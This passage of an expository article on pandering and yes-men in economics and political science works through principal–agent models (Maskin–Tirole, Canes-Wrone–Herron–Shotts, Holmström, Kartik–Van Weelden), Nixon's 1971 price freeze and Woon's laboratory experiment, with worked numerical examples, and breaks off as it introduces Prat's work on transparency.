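# Pandering, Yes-Men and Approval-Seeking Agents in Human Institutions

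## Why would an agent rewarded by approval say what its principal wants to hear?

Pandering, in economics and political science, means choosing what one's judges believe to be right while knowing that something else would serve them better. A politician can pander by backing a popular law. In a firm or a ministry, a yes-man panders by bending reports toward a superior's opinion. Economists study both through principal–agent theory, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) and usually knows more about the matter. Much of that theory is about how to get an agent to work when nobody can watch. Panderers may work very hard, but the problem is that their job, pay or influence depends on the principal's approval. Approval here means a favourable judgement of an action or report, as distinct from how the matter turns out.

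### A president and a price freeze

On August 15, 1971, US President Richard Nixon announced a 90-day freeze on wages and prices, part of the only peacetime controls of this kind in the country's history. *The political economy of wage and price controls*, by Abrams and Butkiewicz, reports from the recordings Nixon made as president that less than a month earlier he had called such controls a scheme to socialize America. According to *Nixon tapes research unearths surprises*, an account of the two economists' work in the University of Delaware's UDaily, Nixon said in February 1971 that broad peacetime controls "will not work". A few days later he noted the "strong support" for them and said one imposed them for "cosmetic reasons", but thought it was too early for that. Abrams and Butkiewicz take this to mean that Nixon expected a freeze to hold only briefly and so wanted it close to the 1972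 election.

Nixon's announcement of price controls was popular. Yergin and Stanislaw (1997), in *Nixon, Price Controls, and the Gold Standard*, report that newscasts gave 90 percent of their coverage to the new policy, all of it friendly, and that the Dow Jones index made a record one-day gain. Nixon won re-election. Inflation then picked up, and a second freeze in June 1973 went badly, with ranchers keeping their cattle from market and farmers drowning their chickens. The government abolished most of the system in April 1974, 17 months after the election.

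In this case the voters are the principal, Nixon is the agent, and votes are the approval. Judging by the support Nixon noted, the voters expected controls to help. That expectation was their prior belief, meaning what a principal thinks likely before the agent acts. Feedback is news of whether the agent's choice was right, received before the principal decides the reward. The voters had none, because that news came after the election.

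The case is a little less clear than it looks from the tapes. Some expert opinion had already moved toward intervention. In May 1970, Arthur Burns, the conservative economist who chaired the Federal Reserve, had called for a board to review wage and price increases, though it would have relied on persuasion. Nixon later wrote that economic reality had forced the decision. Crop failures and higher oil prices also pushed prices up in 1973, regardless of the controls. Even so, the tapes let researchers compare an agent's private forecast with the public act, which they can seldom do.

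### Paying for results, or for a good opinion

Suppose voters in 1971 could have signed a contract that paid the president according to the state of the economy in 1974. Nixon's doubts about wage and price controls would then have given him a reason not to impose them. Rewarding outcomes gives agents a reason to use what they know, whatever the principal believes. When the reward is for approval, knowledge the principal lacks is of little use to the agent unless the principal learns it before judging the agent.

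No electorate signs such contracts, and for a great many jobs no employer does either. Part of the trouble is delay: officials and managers come up for judgement every year or every few years, and many decisions take longer than that to show results. Measurement is a further obstacle. Inflation in 1974 reflected oil and harvests as well as policy, and a president whose pay hung on it would have carried risks beyond anyone's control. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, derives the standard result for an agent who dislikes risk and receives a salary plus a share of measured output. The best share is

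share = 1 / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, c is how steeply the cost of extra effort climbs, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. Set r and c to 1. With a noise variance of 1, the agent should receive half of each extra unit of measured output; with a variance of 9, a tenth.

The problem gets worse when part of the job cannot be measured. In Stole's example, a teacher teaches both basic skills and creativity, but tests measure only the basic skills. Paying for test scores leads the teacher to spend less time on creativity. The more easily the teacher can substitute one for the other, the less the best contract pays for scores, and in some cases it pays nothing for them. Even when both parties can see a fact, they often cannot write an enforceable contract on it, in which case economists call it unverifiable. For example, a minister may know that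 an adviser's warning was sound but be unable to prove it in court.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the MIT economist Bengt Holmström (2016) describes making the same shift, from models narrowly about pay for performance to models of employees with many tasks, whom firms steer largely by means other than money. Pay for performance suits jobs whose success is easy to quantify, according to Baskin's summary of the argument in *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives*. Evidence on other jobs was thin for a long time. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, Prendergast's (1999) survey of theory and data, found considerable evidence that people respond to pay for performance, but little knowledge of how firms motivate workers whose output is hard to measure. Officials, advisers and many managers are such workers, so they have to be judged by somebody's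 opinion of them. An opinion is available when it is needed and can cover the whole job, including the parts that have no number, but the person who holds it usually knows less than the agent does.

### Why agreement looks like competence

In a simple example, a principal thinks policy A is 70 percent likely to be right and policy B 30 percent likely. Half of all officials are able, and their analysis finds the right policy 90 percent of the time. The other half find it 60 percent of the time. The principal cannot tell which officials are able, and for now every official recommends what their analysis shows.

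An able official recommends A if A is right and the analysis finds it (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63), or if B is right and the analysis errs (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). That makes 66 percent of the time. For a less able official the same sum is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that someone who recommends A is able:

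0.66 / (0.66 + 0.54) = 0.55

and the chance that someone who recommends B is able:

0.34 / (0.34 + 0.46) = 0.425

The principal initially gave each official a 50 percent chance of being able. That estimate has risen to 55 percent for the official who agreed with the principal and fallen to 42.5 percent for the one who disagreed. This can happen even if the principal isn't vain. Mistaken analyses contradict a sensible prior more often than sound ones do, so less able officials dissent more often, and a principal who knows nothing else is right to lower their estimate of a dissenter's ability. The estimate falls by the same amount for an able dissenter, although an able official whose analysis favours B is correct 79 percent of the time.

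Feedback would correct this, because if the principal learns that the recommendation was right, the chance that the agent is able rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent, whichever policy the agent recommended. Without feedback, a dissenter gets no credit for being right. In an account of research on presidents and public opinion, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) called this imbalance an "asymmetric burden of proof".

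With these numbers, the principal loses little if officials respond by recommending A every time. Their recommendations are right 70 percent of the time, compared with an average of 75 percent when they are honest. The less able officials improve from 60 percent to 70, because the principal's prior was more accurate than their analysis. The whole loss comes from the able officials, who fall from 90 percent to 70. Only they pander in the strict sense, because only they had good reason to think B the better choice.

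### Able, or on the right side?

The principal in that example wondered whether the official was any good. Voters often worry instead that the official may be competent but want something different from what they want. An agent is called congruent when he wants what the principal would want if fully informed. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* builds its theory of accountable government around voters' uncertainty about whether officials are congruent. Every official in the model knows which of two actions is best for the public, but noncongruent officials prefer the other one.

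Suppose the prior that A is right is still 70 percent and half the officials are congruent. If all officials follow their own preferences, congruent officials choose A whenever it is right, 70 percent of the time, and noncongruent officials choose it the other 30 percent. An official who picks A is therefore congruent with probability 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 70 percent. For an official who picks B, the probability falls from 50 to 30 percent, and the public has the same doubt about a congruent official who picked B because the public needed it.

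| What the principal has seen | Chance that the official is able | Chance that the official is congruent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Choice of A, no feedback | 55% | 70% |
| Choice of B, no feedback | 42.5% | 30% |
| Either choice, and it was right | 60% | 100% |
| Either choice, and it was wrong | 20% | 0% |

In both columns, the agent has a reason to agree with the principal. An agent signalling ability fears looking mistaken, while one signalling congruence fears looking disloyal. Expertise doesn't protect the second agent, because the principal never doubted it. Maskin and Tirole cite a model by Stephen Morris in which an adviser shares the principal's aims exactly but still withholds the truth, because honest advice might make the adviser seem racist, for example.

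The two also differ in who gains when agents conform. Weak officials gain by deferring when ability is uncertain, as the sums above showed, but when loyalty is uncertain, the public can gain from the conformity of noncongruent officials, whose own wishes run against the public's. Maskin and Tirole note that a noncongruent official may simply represent another group of voters, which brings in conflicts between majorities and minorities that a model of talent alone leaves out.

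All these figures assume that officials act on their own analysis or their own wishes. But an official who has seen the table has a reason to choose A whatever their analysis or wishes, and the principal can work that out. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Maskin and Tirole find one in which every official takes the popular action, provided that there is no feedback and officials value staying in office above getting their way on the decision (the next section takes up when this happens). Voters in this equilibrium hold no false beliefs about their officials, but they learn nothing about them, and what the officials know about the policy goes unused.

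### How the same motive produces work

An agent who tries to look good without deceiving anybody sounds like a paradox, and it is the central feature of the best-known model of career concerns, the incentive to act so that others form a good opinion of one's ability or motives because future jobs depend on it. The model comes from Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in its mathematics; the results survive qualitatively.) The agent's output is the sum of three things:

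output = ability + effort + noise

At first, nobody knows the agent's ability, not even the agent. Employers see total output but not its components. They pay no bonuses, and each year's wage equals what they expect the agent to produce that year, so a good year benefits the agent only by raising later wages.

Employers compare output with what they expected and move their estimate of ability by k times the surprise, where

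k = var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(noise))

If ability varies a lot among agents and noise is small, a surprise probably reflects ability and k is near 1. If noise dominates, k is near 0. With a variance of 1 for ability and 3 for noise, k = 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. In this example, the average agent has an ability of 10, a career lasts two years, next year's money is worth as much as this year's, and effort e costs the agent e²/2. One more unit of effort raises output by 1, the estimate of ability by 0.25, and next year's wage by 0.25. The agent adds effort until its marginal cost, e, equals that wage gain, so e = 0.25.

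Employers can do this calculation too, so they expect an output of 10.25 and attribute 0.25 of it to effort. If output is 14.25, which is 4 more than they expected, they raise their estimate of ability to 11. If it is 10.25, they leave the estimate unchanged. On average, the agent's effort does not improve its reputation.

The agent makes the effort because employers expect it, and falling short would lose more in wages than it saves in effort. If the agent slacks off entirely, output averages 10, but employers still subtract the quarter-unit they attribute to effort, so their estimate falls on average to 9.9375. The agent loses 0.0625 in wages and saves only 0.03125 in effort, a net loss of 0.03125. Working twice as hard as expected leads to the same net loss.

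The employer gets real work without writing a contract on output, but the amount of work need not be efficient. A unit of effort yields a unit of output, so the efficient level here is e = 1, four times the first-year effort in a two-year career. In the final year, with no later wage to influence, effort drops to zero. Longer careers raise first-year effort because first-year output counts in every later estimate, with a weight of 1/4 in the second year's wage, 1/5 in the third's, 1/6 in the fourth's and so on. Over an eight-year career these weights add up to about 1.1, so the newcomer works slightly too hard.

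This fairly happy result depends on the assumption that whatever lifts the agent's reputation also lifts output. If employers saw only how much they liked the agent's reports, an hour spent guessing the boss's opinion would raise next year's wage just as an hour of honest analysis does. The boss would allow for the flattery, but the agent would have to supply it anyway. Holmström concludes that career motives can be "beneficial as well as detrimental", depending on how closely the agent's return in reputation tracks the firm's return in money. These returns can diverge even without flattery. Suppose a risk-averse manager is considering a profitable project whose result would reveal the manager's ability. Employers' current estimate of that ability is as likely to be too high as too low, so the project would not raise the manager's wage on average but would make it considerably more uncertain,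 which gives the manager a reason to turn it down.

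## When does an official who knows better choose the popular policy?

In the equilibrium that Maskin and Tirole call full pandering, every official takes the popular action. This equilibrium depends on a strong desire for office and a lack of feedback. Both conditions vary in degree and are represented by numbers in the model, so we can calculate how much voters gain or lose by holding an election.

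### Elections without feedback

In each of the model's two periods, an official chooses between two actions. Voters believe that one of them, the popular action, is right with probability p > 1/2. The first official, who knows which action is right, is congruent with probability π > 1/2. In the election that follows the first choice, voters keep this official or draw a replacement from the same pool. Whoever holds office in the second period faces no further election and does as they please. Each right action is worth 1 to the voters, so they can get at most 2.

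The strength of an official's wish to stay in office is

δ = β × (G + R) / G

where G is the satisfaction of getting one's way on a decision, R is what office itself brings in perks and prestige, and β is how much a gain next period counts relative to the same gain now. A second term is worth β × (G + R), because the official will hold office and also get their way. Giving way today costs G. With β = 0.8, G = 1 and R = 1.5, δ is 2, and the official will sacrifice today's decision to win the election. With δ below 1, the official will not.

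Suppose voters get no feedback before the election. If voters decided everything themselves, they would take the popular action twice, for an expected payoff of 2p. An official they cannot remove (Maskin and Tirole's "judge") follows his or her own preference twice, which gives voters 2π. An elected official with δ above 1 panders in the first period and follows his or her own preference in the second, which gives voters p + π. That is the average of the other two payoffs, so it is never better than both.

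In the fourth case, the official is elected and has δ below 1. Let p = 0.55 and π = 0.7. The official follows their own preference, so the first decision is right with probability 0.7. Voters see the popular action 52 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45), and it raises their estimate of the chance that the official is congruent from 70 to 74 percent. The unpopular action lowers the estimate to 66 percent. A newcomer has a 70 percent chance of being congruent, so voters replace an official who chose the unpopular action. The second decision is then right with probability 0.385 + 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.721, where 0.385 is the chance that a congruent official chose the popular action and stayed, and 0.48 × 0.7 is the chance that voters replaced the official with a congruent one.

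| Who decides | Voters' expected gain | With p = 0.55, π = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters themselves | 2p | 1.10 |
| An official whom voters cannot remove | 2π | 1.40 |
| An elected official, δ above 1 | p + π | 1.25 |
| An elected official, δ below 1 | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.42 |

When officials want office more strongly, election goes from the best arrangement in the table to one that is worse than no election. Being able to dismiss suspect officials adds only 0.02, because a choice of action alone is very weak evidence about the person who made it. A panderer yields 0.15 less than an official whom voters cannot remove. The ranking also depends on how much voters know. If the issue is familiar and p is 0.8, the panderer yields 1.50 and the irremovable official 1.40, but voters would get 1.60 by deciding for themselves.

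The same official can have a motive to pander on one decision but not on another. Maskin and Tirole's example is whether to go to war. If an official with δ = 2 faces a decision that matters to them three times as much as an ordinary one, their δ for that decision falls to 2/3 and they follow their own judgement. This assumes that the value of staying in office stays the same as the stakes rise, which seems unlikely for a war.

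In the pandering equilibrium, voters learn nothing about the official, so they have no reason to prefer keeping the official to choosing a replacement. In theory, an equilibrium in which everyone takes the *unpopular* action would sustain itself equally well. Maskin and Tirole rule out this second equilibrium by adding a very small number of officials who care little about office and always follow their own preferences. Among these officials, those who take the popular action are more often congruent, which is enough to make voters prefer keeping officials who take it.

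A softer punishment would help in principle. An official with δ = 2 follows their own preference as long as the popular choice raises their chance of re-election by no more than 50 percentage points. A rule that gave officials who made the popular choice a 50% chance of re-election, and the others no chance, would meet this condition and give voters 1.41. But voters would have to commit to the rule in advance, and Maskin and Tirole assume that they cannot.

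### When results arrive before the vote

Now let q be the chance that voters learn whether the official's first action was right. If they do, they keep an official who was right and dismiss one who was wrong.

Take a congruent official who knows that the unpopular action is right, in a country where everybody else panders. If this official panders too, they keep the job unless feedback exposes the mistake, which is worth δ(1 − q). If they choose rightly, they get the satisfaction of the decision, worth 1, and keep the job only if feedback arrives, worth δq. Pandering pays as long as

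δ(1 − 2q) ≥ 1

There can also be an equilibrium in which everybody chooses rightly, and it depends on the noncongruent official. Suppose voters keep any official about whom they have no news. A noncongruent official who does the wrong thing gains 1 today and loses a second term, worth δ, with probability q. The official therefore behaves if

δq ≥ 1

Voters then get 1 + π, or 1.70 with the values above. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering" because the official is trying to please voters who will be better informed by election day, though the pandering itself involves no action that voters would regret. But a noncongruent official who has behaved well wins re-election and then does the wrong thing in the second period.

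With δ = 2, full pandering can persist up to q = 0.25, and right choices become possible from q = 0.5. With δ = 10, full pandering can persist up to q = 0.45, and right choices become possible from q = 0.1. The stronger motive widens both ranges enough that they overlap between q = 0.1 and q = 0.45.

| Chance of feedback (q) | δ = 2 | δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Full or partial pandering | Full or partial pandering |
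| 0.2 | Full or partial pandering | Full pandering or right choices |
| 0.4 | Partial pandering | Full pandering or right choices |
| 0.6 | Right choices | Right choices |

An official who badly wants office fears losing it through unpopularity or exposure, depending on how voters treat officials they have no news about. In the overlap, two countries with identical officials and news could end up with 1.25 and 1.70, and the model does not predict which will get which. Nixon's price freeze looks like a case of high δ and low q.

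Under partial pandering, the remaining entry in the table, only noncongruent officials pander, while congruent officials do what is right. When the popular action is right, a noncongruent official takes it with probability 2 − 1/p, which is 18 percent at p = 0.55, and otherwise takes the wrong, unpopular one. Both types then choose the unpopular action equally often, so an unpopular choice is no evidence of bad motives. Voters without news are therefore indifferent between keeping and replacing the official, and need not punish unpopularity heavily. With δ = 2 and q = 0.4, the voters' gain is 1.51, compared with 1.40 from an official they cannot remove.

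The result that every official chooses rightly at high q depends partly on the model's short horizon. If newcomers also faced re-election, voters would expect them to behave better than an incumbent in a last term, and would want to replace even an official who had done nothing wrong. Maskin and Tirole note that it would then no longer be an equilibrium for every official to choose rightly. Something like partial pandering would replace it, with voters re-electing only officials whom feedback had shown to be right.

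Institutions can raise q. Maskin and Tirole mention independent evaluators such as the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which reviews government spending. They tentatively suggest that such bodies rarely answer to voters because an evaluator who needed votes would have the same reason to pander as the officials under review.

### Why find out?

So far officials have known the right answer without effort. Now suppose that learning it takes time or political effort, valued at c. A congruent official who cannot be removed and does not study the question will take the popular action and be right with probability p. Studying the question makes success certain, an expected gain of (1 − p)G. With p = 0.55, G = 1 and c = 0.2, the gain is 0.45, which exceeds c, so studying is worthwhile.

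An elected official also faces a 0.45 probability that the study will favour the unpopular action, and taking that action loses the election. If a second term is worth 0.8, this adds an expected loss of 0.36 and brings the total to 0.56, which is more than the gain from the study. So the official skips the study and does the popular thing. An official who values a second term at 0.8 would follow the study's result if they had it, but the risk of losing office is enough to stop them from seeking it. The files would then contain no private forecast like Nixon's that could be held against them later.

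Maskin and Tirole add that politicians are willing to spend money on polls to learn what voters believe. In their model, all of this polling is wasteful because voters' beliefs do not affect which action is right. They concede that this overstates the case against elections.

### Officials who want to look able

Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts studied the other doubt voters may have, which is about an official's competence. Their 2001 model, *Leadership and Pandering*, is a standard starting point for later work, and *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Devdariani and Hirsch, 2022) restates it compactly. In the model, everyone wants the right policy, and able officials always know which one that is. Less able officials have imperfect information, but it is still better than the voters' prior beliefs, so voters are worse off whenever such an official defers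 to them.

In this version, able officials never pander. They value a second term only as a chance to make good policy, so they will not give up a certain success now for a possible one later. The officials who pander are the less able ones, who choose the popular policy even though they believe it is probably wrong.

Whether an official who knows better chooses the popular policy depends on the challenger. Suppose the popular policy is right with probability 0.6 and half of all incumbents are able. Able incumbents always read the situation correctly, and less able ones do so 70 percent of the time. If incumbents follow their information, choosing the popular policy raises the chance that the incumbent is able from 50 to 53 percent, and choosing the unpopular one lowers it to 47 percent. If voters then learn that the policy worked, that chance becomes 59 percent, whichever policy it was.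 If they learn that it failed, they know the incumbent is less able. Voters compare these figures with the challenger's chance of being able.

| Challenger's chance of being able | Voters without news | What helps the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Keep the incumbent after either policy | Not failing visibly |
| 50% | Keep after the popular policy, replace after the unpopular one | The popular policy |
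| 55% | Replace after either policy | Succeeding visibly |
| 65% | Replace, whatever the news | Nothing |

Pandering occurs in close races. An incumbent who is comfortably ahead can lose only if their policy is shown to have failed, and one who is somewhat behind can win only if it is shown to have succeeded. If voters are equally likely to learn the outcome of either policy, both incumbents do best by choosing the one more likely to be right. Either incumbent may therefore improve their chances by doing something unpopular, which Canes-Wrone and colleagues call leadership. An incumbent who is hopelessly behind has no electoral reason to distort their choice of policy.

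In the even race, a less able incumbent whose information favours the unpopular policy believes it has a 61 percent chance of being right. The popular policy still gives the incumbent a better chance of re-election unless feedback is more than 82 percent likely.

The model's oddest result concerns an incumbent who is somewhat behind when voters are more likely to learn the outcome of one policy than the other. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of learning how the popular policy turned out and a 90 percent chance of learning about the unpopular one, perhaps because it is a dramatic break with the past. A less able incumbent has information favouring the popular policy, which is then right with probability 0.78. Choosing that policy wins re-election 8 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.78), while choosing the unpopular policy, which is probably wrong, wins it 20 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.22).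 An incumbent who cares enough about office is therefore tempted to choose the unpopular policy and hope that voters see it succeed. Canes-Wrone and colleagues call this "fake leadership". The calculation shows only that such incumbents would not all choose the policy they think is right. Voters who expected fake leaders would revise their opinion of unpopular policies, which limits how many incumbents can act this way.

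Shotts has written about a real case, Earl Warren's 1950 re-election campaign for governor of California. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Warren championed an act requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists, seven months after he denounced a similar oath for University of California faculty. The race was difficult, his opponent had made Communist influence an issue, and polls showed that the public wanted such laws. Warren's later writings show that he believed the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work. They are weaker evidence than Nixon's tapes because he wrote them after the event, when he had become famous as a liberal Chief Justice. The case may also fit Maskin and Tirole's model better than this one, since the oath could presumably settle doubts about Warren's sympathies rather than his talent.

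### Voters who decide when to look

In both models, chance determines whether voters get feedback on a policy. Real voters can often find out how a policy is working if they make the effort, and Devdariani and Hirsch give the voter in their model that option. She investigates only when what she learns might change her vote.

In the earlier example, the incumbent is ahead and the challenger has a 40 percent chance of being able. The voter plans to keep the incumbent, so checking a policy helps her only if it reveals a failure. If incumbents follow their information, the popular policy fails 11 percent of the time and the unpopular one 21 percent. Checking the popular policy would raise the chance of having an able official next term by about 4 percentage points, and checking the unpopular one would raise it by about 8. A voter who is willing to check for a gain of 6 points but not for 4 will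 therefore check only the unpopular policy. This gives a less able incumbent, who would have kept office with either policy if nobody checked, a reason to choose the popular one. Only some less able incumbents can do this in equilibrium, because if all of them did, every unpopular policy would come from an able official and voters would have no reason to check it.

An incumbent who is slightly behind, by contrast, wants the voter's attention. The voter plans to replace them and will look only for a success, which is more likely after the popular policy. Choosing the popular policy therefore helps the incumbent both when they want attention and when they want to avoid it. Devdariani and Hirsch conclude that this kind of attention can cause pandering but never fake leadership, which requires some other reason for voters to learn more about unpopular policies.

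Voters gain when information about policies is very easy to get, because they always examine it, and are unaffected when it is so hard to get that they never do. In between, they examine some policies and not others, so a well-meant programme that makes information on government performance somewhat easier to get can leave them worse off. Harm is not inevitable even then, because an incumbent who expects voters to examine an unpopular policy may choose it for the chance to be "caught in the act of being good".

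Voters may also misread the news they get. In late 2014 Georgia's currency, the lari, fell sharply against the dollar, and many Georgians who earned in lari had debts in dollars. They turned against the governing party, although it did not control the exchange rate. Devdariani (2022), in *Agency Problems in Political Science*, adds such shocks to the competence model and lets the politician foresee them, while voters know only how well off they are. Only medium shocks give the politician a reason to pander, because very large ones settle the election whatever the politician does and very small ones leave the policy's results easy to read. A politician who foresees moderately bad luck panders as a last gamble, and one who foresees moderately good luck panders as insurance against having misjudged the policy. Overall, the politician's foresight leaves voters worse off.

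Maskin and Tirole briefly consider campaign promises as another source of information for voters. Non-binding promises are uninformative in their model, since every candidate will say whatever wins. If promises are binding, candidates willing to promise anything for office pander both before and after the election. But if candidates promise only what they want to do, and most of them are congruent, the action that most promise is probably the right one, and with enough candidates voters can identify it by counting promises.

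### More than two choices, and more than one official

A choice between two actions leaves no room for compromise or exaggeration. In *Overreacting and Posturing*, executives choose from a whole range of policies, and some of them know nothing about the situation. Voters re-elect those who choose a policy far enough to either side and dismiss those who choose something in the middle, where an uninformed executive would naturally end up. Informed executives therefore overreact when the situation calls for a moderate response, and uninformed ones sometimes choose a bold policy too. These executives exaggerate their confidence and may do so in either direction, so the pull toward the public's favourite action is partly a result of giving officials only two options.

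Officials also choose when to act. In *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation* (Gibbs and Shaver 2026), able politicians sometimes develop a policy that works, less able ones never do, and voters cannot inspect the design. The able ones wait until they have a sound policy. The less able sometimes enact a bad one and ask for patience, hoping to pass for an able politician whose results are slow. For example, suppose half of politicians are able and have an even chance of finding a sound design in each half of the term, and a sound policy has a two-thirds chance of showing results in each half it is in force. If politicians care only about reputation, a less able one enacts a bad policy early 14 percent of the time, enacts one late 21 percent of the time, and otherwise does nothing. About 78 percent of early policies are then sound, compared with 54 percent of late ones. The less able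 act late more often because a sound policy enacted late has less time to show results before the vote, so it is easier to pass off a bad policy as a sound one that needs more time.

*The Unelected Hand* (Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari, 2024) models an elected politician whom a bureaucrat can override with some probability. Voters see only the resulting policy. Bad politicians and bad bureaucrats favour policies that serve special interests, such as lower corporate taxes. A good politician may therefore avoid a corporate tax cut that would benefit the public, for fear of appearing to serve special interests.

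A good bureaucrat who sees this has a dilemma. Overriding the politician corrects the policy, but voters may then dismiss a good politician for a tax cut that the politician never proposed. Letting the pandering pass helps to keep a good politician in office. Lodato and colleagues find that the bureaucrat intervenes when the wrong policy is relatively costly in the circumstances where good politicians want to pander, and goes along with it otherwise. If bureaucrats have enough influence, good politicians give up pandering, partly because office is worth less to someone whose decisions others can overturn. More influence also gives more power to bad bureaucrats, so the best amount for voters can be an intermediate one, just large enough to stop the pandering. (The general case for shielding officials from voters comes later.)

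### Do people reason this way?

All these results assume that voters draw the right inference from a policy choice and that officials anticipate this. Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, tested both assumptions in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh. The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, played the Maskin–Tirole game for money, without feedback, for 30 rounds, half as politician and half as voter. The popular policy was right 60 percent of the time, 80 percent of politicians were congruent, and re-election was worth either three or seven times as much as getting one's preferred policy. In theory, every politician should have pandered and voters should have dismissed anyone who chose the unpopular policy.

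Voters favored politicians who chose the popular policy, but much less strongly than theory predicts. They re-elected 87 percent of these politicians and 55 percent of those who chose the other policy. When re-election was worth three times as much as the policy, this gap was too small for pandering to earn politicians more points. When it was worth seven times as much, pandering earned about 150 points on average and following one's preference about 120, yet most politicians still followed their preference. Congruent politicians who knew that the unpopular policy was right chose the popular one in only 19 percent of cases, and 59 percent of participants never pandered. Voters did better than they would have under full pandering because neither side played as theory prescribes. At the observed rates, the policy was right about 76 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

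This result contradicts the prediction, although there were signs that behavior was moving toward it. With the higher prize, congruent politicians pandered at 11 percent of their opportunities in early rounds and 25 percent in late rounds, while voters became harsher on unpopular choices. When Woon asked participants to explain their decisions, only a few described the logic of the model, noticing that the popular policy would get them re-elected or that politicians who chose it were more likely to be congruent. Those few pandered at 48 percent of their opportunities, compared with 15 percent for everyone else. Professional politicians probably resemble those few more than the rest, since they have won elections before and employ people to plan the next one.

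## When do stronger incentives or closer observation make things worse?

In Maskin and Tirole's election model, voters do better with an official who panders than with one they know has opposing preferences, because the panderer does what voters think is probably right, while the other official always takes the wrong action. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, study officials who disagree with voters about only some decisions. In their model, voters can be better off with an official they know disagrees with them than with one who may agree but worries about voters' opinion.

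### A known opponent or a possible ally

The official in this model privately learns how serious a situation is and chooses between a mild and a strong action. Voters want the strong action only if the seriousness exceeds some cut-off. Congruent officials share that cut-off, while noncongruent officials have a lower one. Voters see the action but not the situation, and revise their opinion of the official. The official cares about both the policy and that opinion.

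Suppose the situation is a foreign threat and the strong action is military intervention. Threat sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so small threats are common and large ones are rare. Intervening against a threat of size s is worth s − 1 to voters, so they want it only when s is above 1. A noncongruent official, here a hawk, intervenes whenever s is above 0.5. Voters and the hawk therefore disagree about the 24 percent of threats whose size is between 0.5 and 1.

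Because hawks intervene more often, holding back makes an official look congruent. Both kinds of official raise their cut-offs by the same amount, and the congruent official's becomes

cut-off = 1 + k × (reputation after holding back − reputation after intervening)

Reputation is the voters' estimate of the chance that the official is congruent, and k is how much the official values having that estimate at 100 percent instead of zero. If half of officials are hawks and k is 1, the congruent official's cut-off rises to 1.2 and the hawk's to 0.7. The congruent official now ignores some threats just above 1, which hurts voters very little, while the hawk stays out of conflicts that would have hurt voters more. If k is 15, the cut-offs are about 3 and 2.5, and both officials ignore threats that voters would badly want them to answer.

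The table shows how much voters gain from having an official who can intervene, compared with the most they could gain if they knew the threat and decided for themselves.

| Chance that the official is congruent | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 84% | 89% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 96% | 49% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A slight concern for reputation helps whenever voters have any doubt about the official. When that concern is strong, voters do worse with an official who is 90 percent likely to agree with them than with one they know is a hawk. They also lose about half their gain when the chance of agreement rises from 10 to 50 percent, even though the pool of officials has improved. This happens because an action changes voters' opinion of an official much more when they are unsure than when they are almost certain. At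 10 percent, reputational pressure is just enough to bring the hawk's cut-off to about 1.3, close to what voters want. At 50 percent, it pushes both types of official far past that point, and the hawk serves voters better than the official who agrees with them.

Kartik and Van Weelden also use Nixon as their example. When deciding whether to open relations with China, a known anti-communist could serve voters better than a more moderate president who was afraid of looking soft on communism.

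The result requires a large k, real doubt about the official, and a known opponent who is better for voters than someone who always takes the action that looks good. If threats averaged 0.4 instead of 1, the hawk would do more harm than an official who never intervened, and voters would prefer any panderer to the hawk. The result also requires that voters can't see clearly how serious the situation was, though it changes little if they get a noisy signal of it.

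Candidates can sometimes escape the trap by admitting that they disagree with voters. If k = 15, half the pool are hawks, and office is worth at least 15 in itself, there is an equilibrium in which congruent candidates always say they agree with voters and hawks admit to being hawks about 92 percent of the time. When two candidates say different things, voters lean toward the admitted hawk, who has no reputation left to protect. Voters get 82 percent of the possible gain instead of 49. But if only 10 percent of candidates are congruent, candour reduces voters' gain from 96 percent to 82, because hawks serve voters better when voters are unsure whether they are hawks.

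### Honest officials who overshoot

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's *A Political Theory of Populism* (2013), politicians can choose any point on a left–right scale as their policy. The model is motivated by Latin America, where voters have often suspected politicians of secretly serving a rich elite. Honest politicians in the model want what the median voter wants, while those captured by the elite want a policy further to the right. Voters observe policy imperfectly and re-elect politicians whose policies look left-wing enough.

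Suppose voters and an honest politician want policy 0, while a captured politician wants 1. A politician's loss from missing their target is the square of the distance, and each unit further left adds 20 percentage points to the chance of re-election. (The full model derives this figure from voters' beliefs.) If office is worth 5 on the same scale as the loss, each politician moves half a unit left of their target, so the honest one chooses −0.5 and the captured one 0.5. If office is worth 10, the honest one chooses −1 and the captured one chooses 0, which is what voters want.

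Voters dislike the policy of −1 but are right to reward it, because the honest politician is still to the left of the captured one and will go back to 0 when there is no further election to win. Acemoglu and colleagues find that this overshooting grows with the value of office, the distance between voters and the elite, and voters' suspicion that politicians are corrupt. Like Kartik and Van Weelden, they find that policy can be worse for voters than what a biased politician with no reputation to protect would choose.

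### Seeing the result or seeing the choice

What the principal can observe matters as much as how strongly the agent wants approval. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes information about what an agent did from information about the outcome.

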